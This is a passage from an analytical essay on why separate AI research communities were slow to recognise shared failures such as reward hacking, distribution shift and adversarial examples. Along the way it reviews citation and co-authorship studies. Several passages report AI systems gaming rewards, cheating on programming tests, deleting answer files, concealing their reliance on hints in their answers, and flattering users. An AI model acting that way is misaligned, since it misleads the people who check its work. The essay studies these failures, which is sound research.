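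*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer parallel to the coin. Language models were trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The feedback was therefore always right, but the models learned to pursue the position instead of the answer, and their behaviour also changed on data unlike their training data. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Young, who gave reasoning models misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, so someone who read only the answer would not have known that the model had relied on the hint.

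## How separate the communities are, measured by citations and co-authorship

Most of the evidence about separation so far comes from the reference lists of individual papers. Several research teams have counted citations or co-authored papers in bulk, which helps show whether those lists are typical.

### Language processing and other fields

*We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) traced 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 natural language processing papers and 1.8 million citations to them. A program sorted the papers they cited, and the papers that cited them, into 23 fields by title and abstract, with 86% accuracy. Computer science received 81.8% of the outgoing citations, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%.

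To express the diversity of these citations in one number, they used the index

1 − Σ *p*_f²,

where *p*_f is the share of citations that go to field *f*. This is the probability that two citations picked at random go to different fields. If half go to computer science and half to linguistics, the index is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. If the split is 90% to 10%, it is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18.

The paper's abstract gives the index as falling from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, but the main text gives 0.31 for incoming citations and a fall of only 0.18 for outgoing ones, which would leave the outgoing index at about 0.40. Other figures in the paper support the lower value. Computer science received about 54% of outgoing citations in 1990 and 83% in 2020. With 83% in one field, the index cannot be higher than 1 − 0.83² = 0.31.

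Growth probably explains part of the change. In 1980 language processing was a small field with little literature of its own to cite, and only 5% of its citations went to other language-processing papers. By 2020 the share was 40%, and in 2022 it reached the average for all 23 fields.

The index is also a poor measure of the boundaries that matter most here, because robotics, computer vision and computer security mostly count as computer science. A language paper that cites DAgger, a method for training robots and other systems by imitation, slightly lowers the index even though it draws on another community's work.

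### Citations between subfields

*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) measures some of those boundaries directly, using papers on language, vision and general machine learning from 2015 to 2024. It compares the number of citations with the number expected if researchers ignored which community a paper came from. Between 2022 and 2024, each community cited itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected. Vision papers cited machine learning at close to the expected rate, but all other citation between communities was well below it, and language and vision were the furthest apart. The two earlier periods showed a similar pattern.

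A ratio above 1 does not mean that researchers overlooked anything useful, because a paper on translation would have to cite other papers on translation even if its authors had read everything.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found a different trend in five subfields. The relative strength of citation within each subfield gradually declined, from 2.0 to 0.4 for general AI, and the study concludes that most of the subfields are opening up. But the relative strength of citation between general AI and the other subfields was still only about 0.2 to 0.6. The two studies divide the field differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Neither gives much reason to think that researchers now cite other subfields as freely as their own.

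### AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics both study harm from AI systems. Safety researchers have focused on keeping systems reliable and under control, including very capable future systems that might cause a catastrophe. Ethics researchers have focused on fairness, accountability and harm that people already suffer. Some critics of safety research object that talk of catastrophe takes money and attention away from present harm. Some engineers complain that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system.

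Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for this divide in co-authorship. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. They counted a paper as pure safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They classified authors the same way, using the matching terms from all of each author's papers.

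| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. They describe the collaborators as working exclusively in one field, but the calculation covers only authors with two or more papers, and 51% of those authors are mixed.

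Judging by their other published figures, Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned each mixed author to either safety or ethics. Safety authors had 73.5% of their links with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2% with other ethics authors. For every 100 links between the sides, this makes about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, within a side, so the calculation seems to include only two groups. Roytburg and Miller cannot simply have left the mixed authors out, because then no links would cross between the sides. A shared paper's terms would appear in both authors' records, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never share one. If they did assign mixed authors to sides, about five in six collaborations are between people who lean the same way.

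The method produces some of this agreement. Co-authors share the terms in their joint papers, so their scores tend to be similar. If two people have each written two papers, including one they wrote together, half of each record is the same. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling also removes this built-in similarity, so the check cannot show how much of the 83.1% comes from shared papers.

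The second main result is that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between a safety author and an ethics author. The abstract instead attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the 88.1% fell only to 86.4%. Almost all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having written with a great many others, and it would exist without any divide between safety and ethics.

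The share of author pairs connected by a short chain is better evidence of a divide. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics authors were slightly better connected to safety authors than to each other.

Sorting papers by keyword causes errors in both directions. "Reward hacking" is on the safety list and "predictive policing" is on the ethics list, so papers about closely related failures can be classified differently because of their vocabulary. The safety list also includes "testing" and "validation", so an ethics paper that mentions validating a survey could count as mixed. The 51% may therefore exaggerate how many people work on both subjects. The data show some separation, but the headline figures overstate it.

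### AI and the fields that apply it

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined citations since 1950. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while recent ones cite mainly mathematics and computer science. Social scientists have not cited AI research in proportion to its growth, and they seldom cite work from companies. Frank's *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* warns that social consequences may therefore go unnoticed before systems come into use. This is plausible, but the citation study counted references and did not look for overlooked consequences.

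*A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* (Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) mapped 1.09 million papers from 1970 to 2017 that used at least one of 594 AI terms. It identified 15 specialities by recording which terms appeared together, including robotics, computer vision, reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms. Nearly half of the papers came from outside computer science, mathematics and statistics. Researchers who published only in those three fields seldom co-authored papers with researchers who mainly applied AI in other fields. A smaller group, many of them in engineering or applied mathematics, connected the two groups.

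This separation may help explain why Kapoor and Narayanan found data leakage in so many fields. A biologist with a co-author from machine learning would have had someone to ask about test data. But computer security was also one of those fields, so working in computer science did not always prevent leakage.

*Fragmentation of AI research*, by Draux for the research data company Digital Science, maps citations among 172 fields from 2014 to 2023. AI, machine learning and computational mathematics were close together. Computational chemistry was far from them, with less than 10% of its citations going to either AI or machine learning. However, the map omits links below 10%, and a warning about a failure could reach another field through a single citation.

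### Why a citation count cannot date a discovery

None of these studies measured whether anyone noticed a failure. Researchers may know about work they don't cite, and they can also cite work without acting on it, as language researchers did when they kept relying on perplexity.

Researchers' practices bear more directly on the question. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot for a planned survey of at least 30 alignment papers. In the pilot, only a few sub-communities tested their systems under worst-case conditions, as security researchers have long urged. None of the papers on training from human feedback or on how networks work internally did so. No paper in the pilot had independent verification, so that problem at least was not confined to one group.

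A stronger test of the thesis would be to trace one failure through several communities and record when each community described it, whom it cited, and when its experiments changed.

### The spread of shared methods

The communities still appear separate in their citations, but their tools have become much more alike. In the early 2010s, vision researchers mainly adopted convolutional neural networks, which look for local patterns in an image. Language researchers later favoured recurrent networks, which read words in order. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer for translation. This network design lets each part of an input draw on every other part. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) reports that transformers were soon leading benchmarks in image classification and speech recognition as well. Vision researchers said they could now easily read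 papers on language, which used to require training in computational linguistics.

*Strengthening Subcommunities* (Peng, Forde and colleagues, 2022) describes the same movement of ideas. Deep learning spread from vision to language and reinforcement learning, and transformers later spread from language to the other two. Researchers also began to share pretrained models, which learn from large amounts of general data before being adapted to a particular task. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that deep learning has grown faster than total research output across the sciences since 2015, while linear and logistic regression have stagnated or lost ground.

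Researchers who share a tool with another community can understand its work more easily, but they may still not read it. *How Does Research Evolve?* found language and vision still far apart in 2022 to 2024, years after both had adopted transformers. A roboticist can download a pretrained language model without learning anything about spurious correlations in language tests.

### Shared blind spots

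If everyone uses the same method, they may miss the same failures. Fishman and Hancox-Li base part of this worry on triangulation, which means checking a conclusion with different methods. Suppose two methods each give the wrong answer in 10% of cases, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be wrong in only 1% of cases, so comparing their answers exposes most mistakes. Two copies of the same model would be wrong in the same 10% and agree every time.

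In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, a second method exposed the asthma pattern. Adversarial examples, by contrast, often fool several neural networks at once, so a second network often fails to expose them.

Fishman and Hancox-Li also expect engineers who use general-purpose models to be tempted to ignore experts in the subject, because the models seem to need no adjustment. They add that alternatives become harder to develop as software, hardware and skills accumulate around one approach. This can make the favoured method look better than it is. Older convolutional networks performed about as well as transformers on large image collections when researchers gave them some of the engineering improvements developed for newer designs.

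Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, blame benchmarks for much of this narrowing. They interviewed researchers and officials, and estimated how many papers used each method from 1993 to 2018. Work on deep learning grew rapidly after 2013, while work on other methods stayed roughly level even as the field grew. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy above all, and large neural networks gained most from more data and computing power. Earlier papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that needed little data could stand out. Tables of benchmark scores have largely replaced these plots.

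Koch and Peterson accept that the concentration on deep learning brought very fast progress. They show that it displaced methods with other strengths, such as being easier to explain, but they do not identify any failure that researchers missed as a result. A shared method could help researchers notice failures sooner, because a weakness found in one community's transformers gives every other community a reason to check its own. *Position* (2026) takes up their criticism and recommends judging papers by their ideas instead of small gains in score. One reason it gives is that the winner often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method.

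Peng and colleagues want the separate communities to have more independence. They object that large conferences use the same review form for every kind of paper and often assign reviewers from other areas. They argue, for example, that a study of how networks learn should not have to beat the best previous results. They propose more specialised workshops and conferences, or sections of large conferences with their own reviewers and criteria. NeurIPS created such a section for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. For years before that, the main conference had accepted fewer than five papers a year proposing new datasets.

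A paper that documents a failure might also do better with reviewers who don't expect a higher score. But Peng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at separate conferences would see less outside work and might dismiss criticism from other areas. They note that reinforcement learning researchers adopted better standards for repeating experiments partly through contact with the rest of machine learning. Their proposal could therefore make failures easier to publish, but other communities might take longer to learn about them.

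## What the cases have in common, where they differ, and other explanations

The table compares the eight failures. Its dates come from the earliest publications and projects described so far, but people had probably encountered most of the failures before then.

| Failure | First met or recorded | Named | Reached other communities | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Economics, 1975 (in people); simulated evolution, by 1994 | "Goodhart's law"; "reward hacking" by 2016 | From 2018, mostly as anecdotes | Researchers corrected the score and published only the final experiment |
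| Distribution shift | Economics, 1974 | "Concept drift", 1986; "covariate shift", 2000 | Machine learning, early 2000s | Separate names; test data from the same source as the training data |
| Spurious correlation and leakage | Statistics, 1899; psychology, 1907; medical machine learning, mid-1990s | "Leakage" by 2012; "shortcut learning", 2020 | Many sciences, often by rediscovery | Test data that contained the same misleading clue |
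| Reality gap | Robotics, 1991 | Robotics, by 1995 | Tests of language agents, 2026 | Very little in robotics; in language processing, agents that did too well looked good |
| Adversarial examples | Computer security, by 2004 | "Adversarial machine learning", about 2010 | Deep learning, by rediscovery in 2013 | Security researchers studied systems with obvious enemies |
| Compounding errors | Robotics, 1989 | General theory, 2006 to 2010; "exposure bias", 2015 | Text generation, 2015 | About twenty years without a general theory |
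| Feedback loops | Economics, 1976 | "Performative prediction", 2020 | Gradually, from about 2012 | Each field held part of the loop constant; few researchers had live systems |
| Goal misgeneralization | Online discussions, 2016 | By 2022 | Reinforcement learning, 2022 | Tests in the training environment; agents too weak to show it |

The longest gaps in the table mean little because they include years before the second field had systems that could fail in the same way. For example, there were no X-ray classifiers in 1899. A fairer measure starts when such systems existed. By that measure, researchers on text generation took up compounding errors within about a year, and reports of language models cheating on tests followed soon after the relevant training became common. But someone could have fooled a linear digit classifier fifteen years before anyone did, and researchers in quantification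 concentrated on one type of shift for almost two decades.

### How the failures stayed hidden

Researchers most often missed a failure because their experiments could not reveal it. Held-out pictures contained the same clues as the training pictures. Reinforcement learning researchers tested agents in the games where they had trained, and recommender researchers scored predictions on logs that an older recommender had influenced. Language researchers measured perplexity with the correct earlier words supplied. Testing with random noise gives almost no hint that adversarial examples exist. Reward hacking, by contrast, is usually visible to anyone who looks. Krcah discovered that the jumping creatures were falling over just by watching them.

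Reward hacking in simulated evolution stayed obscure mainly because researchers had no good way to publish it. Goal misgeneralization had a related difficulty, since the people who first discussed it had an argument but no experiment. Rylan Schaeffer, David Donoho and colleagues describe a recent example in a 2025 paper, also called *Position*, which proposes a conference track for refutations. One group reported that its new training method beat a standard one, but another researcher found that the group had tuned the standard method badly. That researcher thought the field would not value a paper about the error and described it only on Twitter.

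Separate vocabularies did the most harm in research on distribution shift, but they also caused searches for reward hacking to miss the software repair literature. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) surveys work on a point Breiman raised in 2001, that models with equally good scores can differ in other ways. The survey acknowledges that it may have missed relevant work because terms such as "multiplicity" became prominent only recently.

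Fields can also miss a problem by holding constant what another field varies. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) retells an example from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think. Eight experts from different disciplines proposed eight solutions to malnutrition in part of Colombia. Nutritionists looked for the best diet from the foods available at current prices, but farms did not produce enough to feed everyone. Agronomists tried to increase production, but in some villages children stayed malnourished because parasites gave them diarrhoea. Feedback loops and goal misgeneralization fit this pattern, because recommender researchers treated people's tastes as fixed and reinforcement learning researchers treated the agent's surroundings as fixed.

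These obstacles did little to delay recognition of the reality gap in robotics, where researchers could see the failures and publish papers about them. The idea of compounding errors also spread easily from robotics to language processing, although language researchers kept using a measure that hid such errors.

### Psychology and machine learning compared

If a field's habits decide which errors it looks for, they should do so outside machine learning too. In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) drew on hundreds of papers to compare errors in experimental social psychology with errors in supervised machine learning. They found that each field trusts its standard procedure too much. Psychologists assign people to conditions at random and test whether the difference between conditions is statistically significant, but often neglect the variation among the words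 or pictures they show. Machine learning researchers rely on held-out test data and have been slow to give up the assumption that future data will come from the same distribution.

Critics of the two fields also emphasise different measurement errors. In psychology they focus on random noise, which can swamp a small effect in a small study, and in machine learning on systematic error, such as data that describe one social group less accurately than another. Hullman and colleagues attribute this partly to how people use the results. Psychologists mostly want to describe behaviour, whereas lenders may use a model to help decide who gets a loan. This resembles the difference between the robotics and simulation communities, where the intended use also determined which failures counted.

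Hullman and colleagues' comparison of psychology and machine learning supports the argument, but it is not entirely independent of the other evidence, because Kapoor and Narayanan worked on both the comparison and the study of leakage in 17 fields. The comparison also did not measure when each field first noticed an error, and many of the errors it lists occur in both fields. For example, psychologists adjust their analyses until a result is significant, and machine learning researchers adjust theirs until a new method beats the old ones. Long delays can also occur within one discipline. Psychologists had discussed basic flaws in their methods by the 1960s, about fifty years before those flaws became a major concern.

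Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) measured habits more broadly but more crudely in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They used word lists to look for ten values, such as novelty and efficiency, in 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022. Computer vision abstracts stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, while those on operating systems stressed efficiency and performance. Abstracts show what researchers think their readers want, which may differ from what the researchers test. For example, vision researchers can call a method "generalizable" after training and testing it on pictures from the same collection.

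### Whether the systems were too weak

Perhaps nobody studied some of these failures because early systems could do little harm. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggest this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely cited list of five research problems. They found relatively little earlier work on reward hacking or on negative side effects such as the broken vase. They explain that side effects are more likely in complicated surroundings, and that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. Faults in simple systems were also cheap to correct. If an advertising system has an obviously broken feedback loop, the company loses some revenue until engineers replace the system.

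By contrast, they found a large literature on distribution shift and on safe exploration, the problem of letting an agent try new actions without causing a disaster. Even a robot helicopter with limited capabilities can crash while experimenting, and a simple speech recogniser can fail in a noisy room. The difference between the two literatures therefore fits the explanation well.

The weakness of earlier systems explains the late discovery of goal misgeneralization better than it explains the other seven cases, because only an agent with transferable skills can fail this way. It also helps explain why language models began cheating on programming tests when they did. But GenProg was capable enough to delete its answer files by 2010, and a pneumonia model from the 1990s could have led hospitals to send asthmatics home.

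Another reason for neglecting reward hacking was the view, which Amodei and colleagues discuss, that a bad objective merely reflects one designer's incompetence and is not a subject for research. They reply that good objectives are hard to write for general reasons. A cleaning robot sees only part of an office, so if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by closing its eyes. Bleach use may normally track how much a robot cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain.

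Separation can itself make a failure look less studied than it is. Amodei and colleagues' discussion of reward hacking includes Goodhart's law, online advertising and evolved circuits, but not software repair, where Qi and colleagues had checked automatic patches a year earlier. Amodei and colleagues mention a similar gap in work on distribution shift. They recommend methods that make assumptions about only part of a model. In a linear model, for example,

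*y* = *w* · *x* + *v*, with E[*v* | *x*] = 0,

where *w* holds the weights to learn and *v* is noise that averages zero for every input *x*. This is enough to identify *w*, and the same weights still give the smallest squared error if the mix of inputs changes. Econometricians had developed many such methods, but Amodei and colleagues write that machine learning researchers had done little with them because most of the development had taken place in econometrics.

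### Whether all the fields shared one assumption

The communities may have overlooked the same things because they all started from the same idea. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls it the standard model of AI: people specify a fixed objective, and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Control theorists minimize a cost, statisticians minimize expected loss, and operations researchers maximize a reward. According to *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), almost every machine learning problem has the form

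θ* = arg max *f*(θ), for θ in Θ,

where Θ is the set of possible solutions and *f* is the objective. In regression, *f* can be the negative of the average squared error. In reinforcement learning, it can be the expected total reward. If the real difficulty is that nobody can write down the right *f*, reading another field's papers would not help when that field also takes *f* as given.

This explanation applies to reward hacking and side effects, and partly to goal misgeneralization, since researchers tended to equate an agent's goal with its reward function. It explains much less about the other failures, because a robot trained with a good objective can still fall over on a real floor, and a classifier trained to give the right answers can learn a shortcut. Even with reward hacking, people who used the formula did not necessarily believe their objective was correct. Sims and Krcah revised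 theirs repeatedly, and Russell helped prove the 1999 theorem about which extra rewards are safe to add.

Not every field kept the assumption, either. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare a misspecified reward to the principal-agent problem, which economists and legal scholars have long studied. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent, such as an employee, to pursue the principal's objectives. A complete contract would specify the right reward for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one. Courts, customs and a shared sense of what the parties meant fill the gaps in real contracts.

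Economists had begun with something like the standard model. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) recounts that they first assumed a principal could adjust the agent's incentives to cover everything the principal cared about. Their later work on incomplete contracts shows that not every field had this blind spot, and that computer scientists could have learned from economics. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that the implications of incomplete contracts for language models remain underexplored. But the economic theory would not have explained how training gives an agent the wrong interests, because it assumes an agent that already has interests of its own.

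### Careers and scores

Researchers also had professional reasons to pay little attention to failures. Abeba Birhane's *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) examines highly cited machine learning papers and finds that most compare their contributions with narrow technical work and rarely with critical work or work outside the field. The papers emphasise new methods and new theoretical results, which a paper documenting an old method's failure does not offer.

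These incentives can delay recognition even within a single research community, as the repeated failures of defences against adversarial attacks suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues report a disputed case of rediscovery in optimization research. A paper on a method that needs less manual tuning won an award at a leading conference in 2023. Francesco Orabona, who later co-authored work with Schaeffer, objected that the paper's core contribution was already eight years old.

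The effects of incentives and subfield boundaries are hard to separate, because a shared idea of a good result is part of what makes researchers a community. Roboticists and software repair researchers noticed failures that spoiled their results, while simulation researchers could correct the same kind of failure and carry on. Incentives are a weaker explanation for researchers' ignorance of useful work in other subfields. If teams that train language models on programming tests don't use the figures from software repair, it is more likely because they have never seen them or think they don't apply.

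### The hindsight objection

The table includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed, eight in all. It leaves out any that every field missed, so it could understate how much the boundaries between fields keep researchers from noticing failures. It could also overstate this effect, because historians might not think to include a failure that every field learned about immediately. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

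Hindsight also makes old warnings look clearer than they were. Researchers in the 1990s reported many odd results, and a reader who knows what happened later can pick out the few that mattered. Some warnings turn out to be exaggerated. In 2024 a paper in *Nature* and several conference papers predicted that generative models would deteriorate quickly if each generation learned from the output of earlier ones. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these studies trained each new model only on its immediate predecessor's output. Later studies used a more realistic mixture of human and artificial data and found little or no deterioration. Several of Schaeffer's co-authors worked on the later studies, so they are not neutral, but the dispute illustrates why a field may reasonably wait before acting on a warning.

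A fairer study would begin with the warnings, for example by following every strange behaviour reported at one conference in 1999, including those that came to nothing. Evidence about test procedures is less vulnerable to hindsight. Papers record how a community tested its systems in a given year, so a reader who doesn't know which failures later became important can still work out which ones those tests could not detect.

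### Organizational causes

A history of technical subfields may leave out much of what causes accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of Amodei and colleagues' categories with real incidents. In March 2018 an experimental Uber self-driving car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator who was supposed to supervise the car was looking at a phone. Safety researchers had already studied how an agent behaves when its supervisor is absent. But Uber's managers rarely used their ability to check afterwards whether operators had been paying attention. Federal investigators criticized the company's "inadequate safety culture".

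Raji and Dobbe also discuss the Netflix contest, which Donoho had used to illustrate the common task framework. Netflix released customers' viewing records so that contestants could improve its predictions, and customers sued over the loss of privacy, a harm that no prediction score could have measured. The incidents are illustrations chosen to test categories, so they don't show how often organizational failures cause accidents.

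Dividing research by type of harm can create similar gaps. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) compare AI safety, fair machine learning, and research on automated systems that work alongside people. They argue that the failures each community considers reflect what it values. With delivery drones, for instance, researchers on automated systems would calculate where a drone could go and try to rule out collisions. Fairness researchers would ask whether its camera identified some groups less accurately, and whether anyone should use it for surveillance. AI safety researchers would worry about a swarm of drones that misunderstood what people wanted.

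In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) associate the three communities with extinction, inequality and accidents respectively. They warn that each community can define the system it studies too narrowly, as when researchers study how self-driving cars affect traffic without asking whether cars should remain the main form of transport. The four researchers who wrote the first paper also helped write this one, so the two are not independent. Both papers are also interpretations of research cultures, and the researchers admit that their third community is a somewhat speculative grouping.

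*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes a similar complaint about the International AI Safety Report and recommends system safety, an engineering discipline that studies operators, managers and regulations together with the machinery. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that an accident can happen even if every component works as specified. It also describes a program that chose patients for extra medical care, using past spending as a proxy for need. Black patients in the United States had received less care for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated how ill they were. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that the proxy caused it.

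The flattering update to GPT-4o also supports the organizational view, because no barrier between research fields kept the expert testers' doubts from the people in charge.

But organizations can act only on failures they know how to look for. In 2012 even a well-managed company would have had no reason to test an image classifier against changes too small to see. Andrus and colleagues accept that technical work will always rely on abstraction, and Kroll and colleagues call tests of components necessary but not sufficient. A technical remedy may also help many organizations at once. Amodei and colleagues note that a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a method that prevents such damage in one might work for the other.

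Kroll and colleagues also reject research framed around dangers from hypothetical future AI, because they think it distracts from how harm arises in real systems. The history of goal misgeneralization is a reason for caution about that advice, because people worried about hypothetical systems described the failure years before anyone demonstrated it in a video game.

### What separation gains

When research communities that don't read each other's work reach the same result, their agreement can be unusually good evidence for it. In 2013, for example, security and deep learning researchers found the same weakness in neural networks while pursuing different aims. This was better evidence of a general problem than a second study by people who expected the result would have been. Similarly, the discovery of leakage in 17 fields makes it hard to blame one field's data or training.

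Specialists also need time to develop methods for their own circumstances. For example, they developed various remedies for distribution shift, whereas a single community with one standard benchmark might have pursued only one. The people who discussed goal misgeneralization on forums likewise benefited from their distance from machine learning conferences.

These benefits depend on someone eventually comparing the results. Deep learning researchers could have adopted the security community's methods for studying attackers in 2013, but many of them kept measuring only the smallest change that would fool a network.
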